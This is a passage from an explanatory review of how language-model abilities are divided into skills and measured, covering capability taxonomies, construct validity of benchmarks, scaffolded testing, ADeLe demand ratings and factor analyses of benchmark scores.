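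A group's name can still be misleading. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests whose name began "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". Many of the requests were toxic, and GPT-4 ranked low because voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Training GPT-4 to communicate more inclusively would not have raised its rank.

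### Where to stop

ACE divides mathematics into 78 capabilities. *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* divides it into four fields (algebra, geometry, analysis and topology) and three reasoning skills. The paper explains that it uses so few fields because the interactions between more than ten would be too complex to study. This is sensible, since four fields make 6 pairs, ten make 45, and 78 capabilities make 3,003. But that is a limit on what researchers can study, and mathematics might still have more than ten parts.

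The choice also affects the scores. Afkanpour and colleagues calculate an area's score as the plain average of its capabilities' scores. Suppose an area has two capabilities, linear equations and factoring, and a model scores 90% on the first and 60% on the second. The area's score is 75%. If o4-mini had listed three kinds of factoring separately, and the model scored 60% on each, the same model's score for the area would be 67.5%.

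Zeng and colleagues keep every level in the tree instead of committing to one, but their program still has to choose a level when it reports a weakness. The choice depends partly on how many questions there are. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model gets 6 of the 20 questions in a group right. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would do at least this badly 5.8% of the time, which is just above the program's 5% cutoff, so the program doesn't count the group as a weakness. If the model gets 12 of 40 right, its accuracy is still 30%, but the probability falls to 0.8% and the group counts. A bigger benchmark would therefore reveal finer weaknesses, whatever the true structure of the skills. Zeng and colleagues leave it to future work to give people more control over granularity.

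### Two lists for mathematics

*Atomic Thinking of LLMs* leaves out calculation, on the grounds that it is hard to separate from reasoning, that the study is about logic, and that software calculates better. A year later, *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticMathBench, a benchmark whose list of atomic capabilities includes calculation at the most basic level. The two papers share five authors.

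The newer list has ten capabilities in three levels. The first level contains symbol recognition, concept understanding and calculation. The second contains spatial perception, formalisation (translating mathematics into a language that a computer can check), deductive and inductive reasoning, and modelling. The third contains theorem application, self-reflection and learning new knowledge, though the benchmark does not test the last.

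The different purposes explain part of the disagreement. Kuang and colleagues wanted to know how well models would work as agents, and an agent might hand calculation over to a tool. But whether calculation can be separated from reasoning doesn't depend on the purpose. One of their sample calculation problems asks for the smallest number that leaves the same remainder as 16 and as 4 when divided by 3, and the same remainder as 7 when divided by 18. The arithmetic is trivial once you notice that 7 meets all the conditions. Most of the difficulty is in understanding what the conditions require, which is reasoning, so the older work seems to be right about this example.

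Kuang and colleagues made the list by collecting skills from earlier studies, matching them to existing datasets, and removing skills that few people had studied. They then refined it with two experienced lecturers and three researchers who had doctorates in mathematical fields. Their aims included broad coverage and "relative independence". For the questions, they chose 27 datasets after reviewing more than 150 benchmarks. Existing data therefore helped shape the list, and a skill that nobody had tested before was unlikely to be included.

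The tests of planning needed model solutions, or "trajectories". An AI agent attempted 1,372 competition problems, planning for each which listed capabilities to use and in what order. The team kept the 319 solutions with correct final answers, and two people then rejected those with gaps or faulty reasoning, leaving 268. Removing solutions with fewer than two steps or fewer than two listed capabilities left 237, or 17.3% of the original number.

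This filtering makes the reference solutions more reliable, but it also means they can't serve as evidence for the list. The agent had to describe its work in the list's terms, and the team discarded any solution that used only one capability. The labels also barely distinguish some problems from others. Of the 190 text-only problems used to test the choice of capabilities, 97.4% have the label "concept understanding", 96.8% have "deductive and inductive reasoning", and 71.1% have "proof construction and counter-proof", which is not among the ten capabilities.

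### Do different profiles show that the atoms are real?

Kuang and colleagues' main finding is that models with similar final accuracy can score very differently on the separate skills. The table gives some of their results, all for models from 2024 and 2025. "Whole plan" is the score for planning a full solution, and "next step" is the score for continuing a partly finished one.

| Model | MATH, final answers | Calculation | Whole plan | Next step |
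|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 41.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 100.0 | 88.7 | 66.2 | 34.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 98.8 | 43.5 | 8.3 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.0 | 78.8 | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 90.6 | 54.5 | 44.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 85.9 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 30.2 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro both scored perfectly on MATH, but Gemini scored 11 points higher on calculation and GPT scored 19 points higher on writing whole plans. If the calculation and planning tests measured only one general ability, one model should have done at least as well as the other on both.

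However, even a meaningless list can produce different profiles. Suppose someone sorts 1,000 questions at random into ten groups of 100, and two models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. The largest gap between the models across the ten groups would typically be about 12 points through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap in calculation here, because that test has 1,328 questions. But lasting differences can come from anything that distinguishes one test from another, including the answer format, the source of the questions and how strictly a program marks the answers.

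The result for Qwen2.5-Math-72B is the hardest to reconcile with the labels. It solved 85.9% of the MATH problems, most of which require some calculation, but scored 6.0% on calculation. Kuang and colleagues inspected near-zero scores by hand and attributed them to real limitations, not formatting failures. The model may have remembered many MATH answers from training, or the calculation test may contain unfamiliar kinds of calculation, such as difficult integrals. Either way, someone who saw only the 6.0% would badly underestimate how many problems this model can solve.

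The low planning scores of GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B are open to a similar doubt. Kuang and colleagues observe that models often skip the plan and go straight to a final answer. A model that does this will fail a planning test even if it can plan.

They treat the mismatch between final accuracy and the separate scores as a reason to test the parts. If the parts are real, the mismatch points to weaknesses that can't be seen in the final answers. But a mismatch would also appear if the separate tests measured things that have little to do with solving the problems. We can't tell which explanation is right from the profiles alone.

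### Arbitrary, or stable and useful?

The cuts may be arbitrary, but an arbitrary cut can still be useful. The border between two counties could have run elsewhere, yet a health department can use it to compare illness on either side, as long as everyone draws the border in the same place and the comparison helps predict where people will need hospitals. A list of skills could also be worth using if it is stable and supports useful predictions, even if it isn't the only correct list.

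If a list of skills is stable, different people should at least agree on which questions need which skill. The kappa of 0.70 is evidence of this for broad domains, though it comes from labelling papers rather than test questions. In *SkillEval* (2026), a language model discovered 100 skills and assigned them to questions. Three annotators reviewed 780 of the assignments, and the majority accepted 83.6%. This figure probably overstates agreement, because accepting a label is easier than choosing the same one unprompted. For AgenticMathBench, two annotators labelled the competition problems independently, discussed their disagreements, and excluded any problem on which they could not agree, so agreement on the final labels was guaranteed. Agreement alone doesn't make a label a good basis for a benchmark, since people would agree almost perfectly on which questions contain the letter "q".

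Conclusions should also hold when capabilities are divided more finely or more coarsely, and in AgenticMathBench some do not. Llama-4-Maverick beats GPT-5.2 at choosing the next step, 46.1 to 41.0, but loses to it at planning a whole solution, 44.3 to 85.1. Which model is better at "planning" depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains, so the label is too broad to rank the models here. EvalTree's rule about subgroups gives some protection against this, because the program does not report a weakness in a broad category if the model does well on a large part of that category.

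The most informative check is whether the parts predict results that nobody used to make the list. Zeng and colleagues placed new questions in an existing tree and found that accuracy on those in the weak groups was generally below the chosen threshold. This also held when they built the tree from MATH and took the new questions from another benchmark, CollegeMath. Random groups would fail this check, because a group that looked weak by luck would score near the average on new questions.

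Afkanpour and colleagues instead used o3-mini's scores on some of the 78 capabilities to estimate its scores on others with similar descriptions, and the error fell as they tested more capabilities. Both results suggest that cuts based on descriptions can be useful, but they do not show that each group corresponds to a separate skill. For example, if trigonometry questions are harder than the rest for every model, a trigonometry group will pass Zeng and colleagues' check even for a model with no particular weakness in trigonometry.

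The obvious test of AgenticMathBench is whether models with higher planning and feedback scores do better as agents. Kuang and colleagues say the scores indicate how well a model can use its abilities within an agent system, but they tested the abilities separately and did not run such systems. The profiles differ between models, but the list of abilities would have much stronger support if they also predicted which of two models with equal final accuracy was the better agent.

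## Can a test measure one skill only?

A list of skills is useful only if the tests measure those skills. In psychology, a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability (the "construct") that it is supposed to measure. This is hard with language models. A model usually shows a skill by reading a prompt and writing an answer, so a test of almost any skill also tests reading, following instructions and producing the right format. The model may also find the answer by a shortcut instead of using the skill. An evaluator who tries to remove these other demands may also remove information that the skill depends on.

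### The demands of one word problem

GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn per day? The answer is $18, and getting there from scratch makes at least these demands:

| Demand | In this problem |
|---|---|
| Reading | Understand that "the rest" means the eggs left after breakfast and baking |
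| Finding the numbers | Pick out 16, three, four and $2 |
| Everyday knowledge | Know that Janet can't sell eggs she has eaten or baked |
| Planning | Choose the operations and their order |
| Arithmetic | 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Keeping track | Carry the 7 and the 9 into the next steps |
| Following instructions | Give the earnings, not the number of eggs |
| Answer format | Write 18 where the marking program looks for it |

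A wrong answer can come from a failure in any row. A model that answers 9 has probably subtracted correctly and then stopped too early. A right answer isn't conclusive either, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and many models have probably seen this problem in training.

The skills a problem requires also depend on how it is solved. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem as an example and lists its skills as addition, subtraction and multiplication. But a solver can avoid addition by subtracting three and then subtracting four.

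An evaluator could try to test the arithmetic alone by writing the word problem as (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. This removes the story and most of the planning, but the solver now has to know what brackets mean. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish the difficulty of a skill from the auxiliary demands of a test. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while a story or a picture changes only the auxiliary demands.

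### How much the extra demands matter

Young children sometimes fail a test of an ability they have because they misunderstand the question or can't hold back a tempting response. Hu and Frank wanted to know whether such demands lower small models' scores more than large models' scores. They gave two versions of the same tests to 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned.

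For two kinds of reasoning problem, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. To test whether the model could predict the last word of a passage and recognise grammatical sentences, the researchers either asked it a question about the text or measured the probabilities it gave to words and sentences.

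The models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The link with size was statistically significant for every test except the chair-and-coat puzzles, although the gap mostly changed little with size in one model family, Pythia. For the tests with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This matters because a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed earlier on the less demanding versions.

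However, a less demanding test doesn't always isolate a skill better. On the chair-and-coat puzzles, the small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but their preference for odd answers that were not among the choices was much stronger. The two-choice format gave them credit for problems they would rarely have solved on their own.

These models are now small and old, and the results suggest that larger models should have less difficulty with such simple demands. When an evaluator compares a small model with a large one, part of the difference may still come from the format.

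### When isolation removes too much

Banu (2026), in *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?*, describes a small experiment in which Gemma 4 27B worked on three bugs, with three repetitions each. The model performed three skills (finding, editing and testing) separately and also in sequence. Banu reports that testing consistently scored lowest, and explains that a model writing tests in isolation has no information about what was found and fixed.

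This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. On the hardest bug, editing scored lower than testing (0.37 versus 0.42 out of 1). The model was never tested on writing tests on its own with the missing information restored, so writing tests may simply have been harder. The *SWE-Cycle* results fit Banu's explanation better, since models that received repaired code wrote better tests in isolation than within the whole job.

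An and colleagues had six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answer the individual steps of GSM8K problems. The models scored 11–29% on steps labelled "extracting quantitative data from text", yet they solved 78–94% of the whole problems, which is hard to do without getting the numbers out of the text.

The other skills show the same pattern. Granite 3.3 2B averaged 62% on the separate skills, and the problems averaged 3.9 steps. Under the product rule, it would have solved roughly 15% of the problems, but it solved 83%. The isolated tests must have badly understated what this model could do. Perhaps the separate questions left out some of the context, or the marking of intermediate answers was too strict.

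An and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that isolated tests systematically overestimate a model's competence. This looks wrong on GSM8K. Their results on problems about time fit the claim better, since the models scored 42–71% on arithmetic with durations but solved only 18–46% of the whole problems. But a problem with four or five steps should be harder than a single step, even if the isolated tests are perfectly accurate.

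### Changing one demand at a time

An evaluator can write pairs of items that differ in one demand instead of looking for a pure test. Suppose a model gets 95% of bare sums right and 70% of stories containing the same sums. Subtracting the scores shows that the story lowers accuracy by 25 points. If the product rule holds, dividing 70 by 95 is a better comparison, and it suggests that the model turns a story into the right sum about 74% of the time.

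Neither calculation requires the bare sums to test only arithmetic, because both versions share the other demands. But the pair measures only the effect of the story, which still combines reading, everyday knowledge and planning. Separating those would require more pairs, and changing exactly one thing is difficult, as the brackets show.

Another remedy is to supply the parts that the evaluator doesn't want to test. Scaffolded Task Design (STaD), by An and colleagues, keeps the original problem but supplies some of the solution. A "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits the problem into steps, solves them, and writes a version with the first step done, another with the first two done, and so on until only the last step remains. In the Janet problem, the first version states that she uses 7 eggs a day, and the second adds that 9 are left to sell. A model that fails the original and the first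 version but solves the second has a minimum scaffolding level of 2. The researchers keep a problem only if the teacher solves every version, which should remove most problems with a mistake in the supplied steps.

One group of 61 problems about time required unit conversion, arithmetic on durations and an answer in JSON, a structured data format. Qwen2.5 7B solved 67% of them without help and the rest with some help. Llama 3.2 3B solved 10% without help and never solved 59% of them, even when it had every step except the last, which was writing the answer in JSON. For this model, a benchmark of reasoning about time largely tested answer format.

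STaD reveals steps in order from the first, so the last step is the only one it tests with all the others supplied. If a model solves the problem only after being told how many eggs are left, it may be unable to subtract, or it may be able to subtract but not to subtract and multiply in the same answer. To test subtraction alone, an evaluator could keep the story, supply the earlier result of 7, and ask how many eggs remain.

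The supplied steps also reveal part of the plan, since a model given the number of eggs Janet uses no longer has to identify that it needs this number. Each version also gives the model another attempt, because An and colleagues count a problem as solved with help if the model gets any version right. When they replaced the supplied values with uninformative text, accuracy on problems that models had solved with help fell from 100% to about 12%. The information therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but about one in eight of these problems apparently needed only a differently worded prompt.

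The teacher's choices also matter somewhat. With a second teacher, an average of 3.7 of the five most common sticking points stayed the same. The filter is a bigger concern on Math-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where it kept only 773 of about 1,320, probably the easier ones.

### Rating items on several skills

In educational testing, it is common to accept that questions need several skills and to record which ones. The record is called a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill. A 1 means that the question needs the skill, and a 0 means that it doesn't. Here is one for four questions, assuming that the test-taker can read mathematical symbols:

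| Question | Reading | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 × 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A story asking how many eggs are left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Janet problem | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest "all skills needed" model is known as DINA. It treats each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks:

P(correct) = 1 − s if the test-taker has every skill the question needs, and g otherwise.

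Here s is the chance of a slip and g is the chance of a lucky guess. With s = 10% and g = 5%, the model makes these predictions:

| Missing skills | 16 − 7 | 9 × 2 | Egg story | Janet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Reading | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Multiplication | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Subtraction | 5% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Reading and subtraction | 5% | 90% | 5% | 5% |

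No question tests reading alone, yet the scores can show that someone who can do the arithmetic can't read. They can't show whether someone who can't subtract is able to read. The last two rows are identical because every question that needs reading also needs subtraction. Adding a question that needs only reading, such as "Who eats the eggs?", would separate them. A Q-matrix therefore reduces the need for questions that test only one skill, but doesn't remove it.

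### ADeLe

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, use something like a Q-matrix with levels in place of ones and zeros. Their system, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates each item from 0 to "5 or above" on 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Elemental capabilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
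| Knowledge | Everyday; natural sciences; social sciences; formal sciences; applied sciences |
| Extraneous demands | Atypicality; volume |

The extraneous scales deal with some of the impurities described above. Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or something similar, is to have appeared in the training data. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Ten easy additions scored as a single item have a high volume but need no more quantitative reasoning than one addition. A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

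The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. An item is at level 3 if a random sample of 1,000 people would include someone who gets it right at least 95% of the time, but a sample of 100 would not. Zhou and colleagues define an item's level as the highest one that meets the 95% condition, but they must mean the lowest, since larger samples are more likely to include a correct answer. About one person in 100 can solve a level 3 item, and one in 10,000 a level 5 item. These proportions are estimates, and the team left proper calibration to future work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses the rubrics to estimate success rates for the world's population.

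### Can the ratings be trusted?

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, following a written rubric with three example items for each level. To check it, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale, with three people on each item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index known as r_WG:

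r_WG = 1 − s²/σ²,

where s² is the variance of the ratings given to an item and σ² is the variance expected if raters chose every level with equal probability.

The average of 0.86 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because this index can be high even when raters disagree on every item. With six levels, σ² is about 2.92, so two raters who always differed by exactly one level would still score 0.83. That is a big difference on these scales, where one level represents a tenfold change in how many people can solve the item. Random errors of this size would largely cancel out over thousands of items, but a shared bias would not, and the five raters wrote the paper together, so they are not the best people to detect one. Other researchers already reuse the ratings, for example in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), so any bias will spread to their work.

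The choice of GPT-4o seems to matter less. When DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, agreement with the human consensus was 0.83, and its ratings predicted models' results about as well as GPT-4o's. Agreement was 0.74 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and its ratings were moderately worse at predicting results.

### What benchmarks measure

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to examine the construct validity of the 20 benchmarks. If the designers say that a benchmark measures some ability, its items should have a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1 on the matching scale. On all other scales, the mean should be below 2. None of the benchmarks did well on both criteria. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but it met the criterion only on the scale for attention and scanning, the ability to find the relevant details in a text.

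The ADeLe Team later gave 14 of the benchmarks a validity percentage. This is the number of scales a benchmark both should and does cover, divided by the number it either should or does cover. SciBench, a test of scientific problem-solving, scored highest, at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%.

These figures probably make the benchmarks look worse than they are. If every item in a test needed level 3 arithmetic, the standard deviation of the arithmetic levels would be zero and the test would fail the criterion, even though no model could pass it without level 3 arithmetic. Such a test can't rank models across a wide range of ability, but it can show whether a model reaches that level. The limit on other demands is also the same for every model, although level 3 reading is no obstacle to a model that reads at level 5.

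### From ratings to predictions

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues first discard every item rated higher on any other scale. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For the natural sciences, 3,785 of the 16,108 items remained, and Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3.

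The advantage of an ability score over an average score is that it depends much less on the mix of easy and hard items. Llama's average on those items was 62%. Repeating all the level 5 items 500 times would lower that average to below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3.

The ability score for one skill still depends on other skills. An item rated 4 on natural sciences, logical reasoning and attention counts towards all three curves, so a model that reasons badly will also look weaker at science. Its science score would rise if the selected level 4 items required less reasoning.

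Ability scores above 5 are less certain, because the collection has few items that hard. The curves there depend partly on an artificial point with zero success at level 20, which carries half the weight in the fit. The strongest of the 15 models tested, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, already got 84% of the items right. ADeLe is still at version 1.0, and the team has asked other researchers to help build newer versions.

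Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands gives a rough prediction of whether the model will solve it. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. A typical GSM8K item has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model solved 90.5% of the benchmark. The olympiad problems in OlymMATH Hard have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model solved 13.3% of them.

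To make more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model, using the 18 ratings and unguessability as inputs. They compared these predictors with two others that used the text of the items. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Items to predict | ADeLe ratings | Average of word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
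|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On new benchmarks, the AUROC with the ratings fell to 0.75, and both competing methods lost much more accuracy. The predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

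GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, even for the two rival methods, which didn't use its ratings. Those ratings might partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o itself, but that wouldn't explain the rivals' results. Another possible reason is that the researchers had removed about 12% of the items because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

As with EvalTree's groups of questions, good predictions don't show that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities. The earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), reports that six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of taxonomy "is not that relevant", as long as researchers use predictive models to select the dimensions that matter.

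## Do scores across many models reveal separate abilities?

If six of ADeLe's 18 scales predict results almost as well as the full set, models may differ in only a few ways. Researchers can investigate this with factor analysis, a method from psychology for finding a few hidden dimensions that would reproduce the correlations between tests. Anwar and colleagues suggested using it to discover a list of skills.

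Here are made-up scores for four models:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Spelling | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

Each test's average and two numbers per model are enough to reproduce the table. The first number is the model's overall level, which is +20 for A and B and −20 for C and D. The second is its lean towards mathematics, which is +10 for A and C and −10 for B and D. A model's score on a mathematics test is the test's average plus the overall level plus the lean. On a language test, the lean is subtracted instead. Model A therefore scores 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 in algebra and 60 + 20 − 10 = 70 in spelling.

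Algebra correlates perfectly with geometry, and spelling with grammar, while each mathematics test has a correlation of 0.6 with each language test. Each of the four tests has a variance (the average squared distance of its scores from their mean) of 500. The overall level contributes 20² = 400 of this, or 80%, and the lean contributes the other 10² = 100.

The hidden dimensions are called factors, and a test's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. Real scores also contain noise, so researchers must decide how many factors to keep. One common method, parallel analysis, keeps only factors larger than those random numbers would produce. Many studies use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variance, then the best one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It does not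 separate what the tests share from noise.

### Early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks. It found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and named them comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text). The factors were moderately correlated. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in nearly the same way.

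Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests. They expected to find four abilities beneath a general one: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. The statistical model with these four abilities gave impossible negative variances, but one with a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with a typical 40–50% in human test scores. Later papers sometimes credit Ilić and Gignac with a figure of 85%, which comes from Ilić's earlier study of 1,232 models, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023).

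In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied 77 open models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. A single dimension explained nearly 80% of the variance in the models' benchmark scores, and three dimensions together explained about 97%. They interpreted these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. They also used standard benchmark scores and the results of weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks.

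### How many dimensions do newer models need?

Recent studies mostly find that one or two dimensions can summarize models' scores across many benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells in their table had a score. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them from the rest, and found that the predictions were most accurate with two dimensions. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two dimensions explained more than 90% of the variance. This second result is weaker evidence because one of those parts has only six models, and five dimensions can reproduce any six models' scores exactly.

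*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used parallel analysis on scores from ten standard benchmarks, and the results pointed to a single factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) similarly reports one dominant factor across six creative domains, and that factor explained almost the same share of the variance when the researchers left one domain out.

The general factor was weaker in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The factor explained about half the variance, and a second dimension was barely larger than expected from random data. The benchmarks included tests of understanding videos and operating a computer, so they were probably more varied than those in most of the other studies.

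The table below includes two more studies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined how the general factor changed as new models came out. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared models before and after they received the same training, and the table shows the result from before that training.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first dimension |
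|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, parts without gaps | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78–90% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 81.5% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | 70% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on the method as well as the models. In Ilić and Gignac's data, for example, the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, but the first principal component must explain at least 75%, because the average correlation among the 12 tests was 0.73 and (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12 ≈ 0.75.

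Krakauer suggests that the general factor is getting weaker as developers specialise, but notes that four recent models are too few to confirm this. On four benchmarks, the first dimension explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. With four models and four tests, the first dimension would explain around 60% of the variance even if the scores were random, so the 64% is almost no evidence either way.

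### Does a general factor mean there are no separate skills?

Models that do better on one test do better on nearly all of them, and one dimension, called a general factor, explains most of the differences in scores. A single ability may produce all the scores, and the skills that evaluators list separately may just be different names for it. If so, testing each skill separately could be a waste of time.

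But a common cause can make unrelated things correlate. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. For language models, the common cause could be the amount of computation used in training. Suppose it accounts for 80% of the variance in each of ten skills that have nothing else in common. Every pair of skills then has a correlation of 0.8, and the first dimension explains (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 82% of the variance, which is about what the studies find.

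Ruan and colleagues provide good evidence that computation strongly affects scores. They found that, within each family of models, the first dimension rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Time has a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks when the scores cover a long period.

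Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting each benchmark's upward trend. The first dimension's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the general factor remained. But a company can release a small model and a large one on the same day, and subtracting the trend does not remove the difference between them, so most of the remaining 77% could still come from computation.

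Epoch AI describes two hypothetical worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. In either world, a new model would beat its predecessor on most benchmarks.

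The experiment by Zhang and colleagues might seem to favour the deep world. They suspected that some models do well on a benchmark because their training included similar material. To even this out, they fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on each benchmark's own training data before testing them. The first dimension's share rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among models of the Qwen family. Models trained with more computation also tended to rank higher on this dimension.

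However, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model for each of the 24 benchmarks, 1,464 copies in total, so the 24 scores in a model's row come from 24 different copies. The experiment shows that a model that is a good starting point for learning one task is usually a good starting point for learning others, but not that a copy trained on mathematics got any better at medicine.

Another problem is that models from one family are not independent cases. If a base model is good at mathematics and bad at French, ten fine-tuned versions of it will probably have the same profile. An analysis that treats them as ten separate models will count one developer's choices ten times. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and cut them to 591, partly by removing those with similar names and the same number of parameters. Their results were much the same with larger samples of 1,599 and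 2,415. However, models with different names can share a base, so some of the 591 may still be related. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats the base model as a common cause that an analysis must control for.

The results also depend on which tests are included. In the made-up example, if the two language tests were dropped, one number per model would reproduce the remaining scores exactly, and the difference in language ability would no longer show. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that they had no tests of spatial ability and that this may have inflated their general factor. Tests of different skills can also correlate because they share demands, such as reading and following instructions.

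Even a strong general factor can miss differences that matter to a user. In the example, overall level explains 80% of the variance, and models A and B have the same overall level. Yet A scores 20 points higher on both mathematics tests, and B scores 20 points higher on both language tests.

### Do several factors mean there are several components?

The opposite argument is based on studies that find more than one factor. On this view, if it takes three dimensions to describe the scores, models have three separate abilities, and the tests with the highest loadings on each one show what that ability is.

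This conclusion is also premature, because the same scores can support different sets of factors. We could instead describe the four made-up models by a mathematics ability of +30, +10, −10 and −30 and a language ability of +10, +30, −30 and −10. Adding the relevant ability to each test's average gives exactly the same table as before. This version has two abilities and no general factor, whereas the earlier one had a strong general factor and a lean. Statisticians call this change a rotation, and no amount of data on these tests could show which version is correct.

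Burnell and colleagues seem to disagree with the later studies partly because they rotated their factors to make them easier to interpret. Rotation spread the variance among the three abilities they found, and the largest explained only 33%. But the same data also contain a strong general dimension. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component must explain at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or about 58%, of the variance.

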